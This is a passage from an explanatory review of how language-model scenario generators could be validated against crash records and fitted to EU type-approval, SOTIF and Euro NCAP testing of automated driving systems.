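The crash records that Parashar and Fan used would allow such a test. Researchers could give a generator only the crashes before a certain date, then count how many later crashes match its scenarios. They would also need a simple baseline, because a broad template is almost certain to match some crashes. For example, "Both vehicles go straight at an intersection with no work zone" describes 104 of the 235 crashes (44%) and could be written without a language model. A fairer test would count only unusual crashes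 and require the scenario to match the details that caused them.

Official rules also affect how far developers could rely on generated scenarios as safety evidence. Song and colleagues describe the European Union's type-approval regulation, which requires manufacturers to show that an automated driving system is acceptably safe, document their tests and validate any simulation tools they use. A scenario generator would presumably need a similar justification. The standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) deals with hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken. Song and colleagues summarise its testing objective as covering all relevant scenarios, especially the critical ones. A manufacturer that used generated scenarios would therefore have to explain how it decided which scenarios were relevant. Cui and colleagues say that their results do not establish how much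 testing is enough.

Euro NCAP, which rates car safety for European consumers, tests cars using fixed templates that experts write and periodically revise. Parashar and Fan point out that such templates allow comparisons between cars but are not designed to find the weaknesses of a particular one. A generator that adapts to each system may find more faults, but cars that took different tests cannot be ranked by how many they failed.
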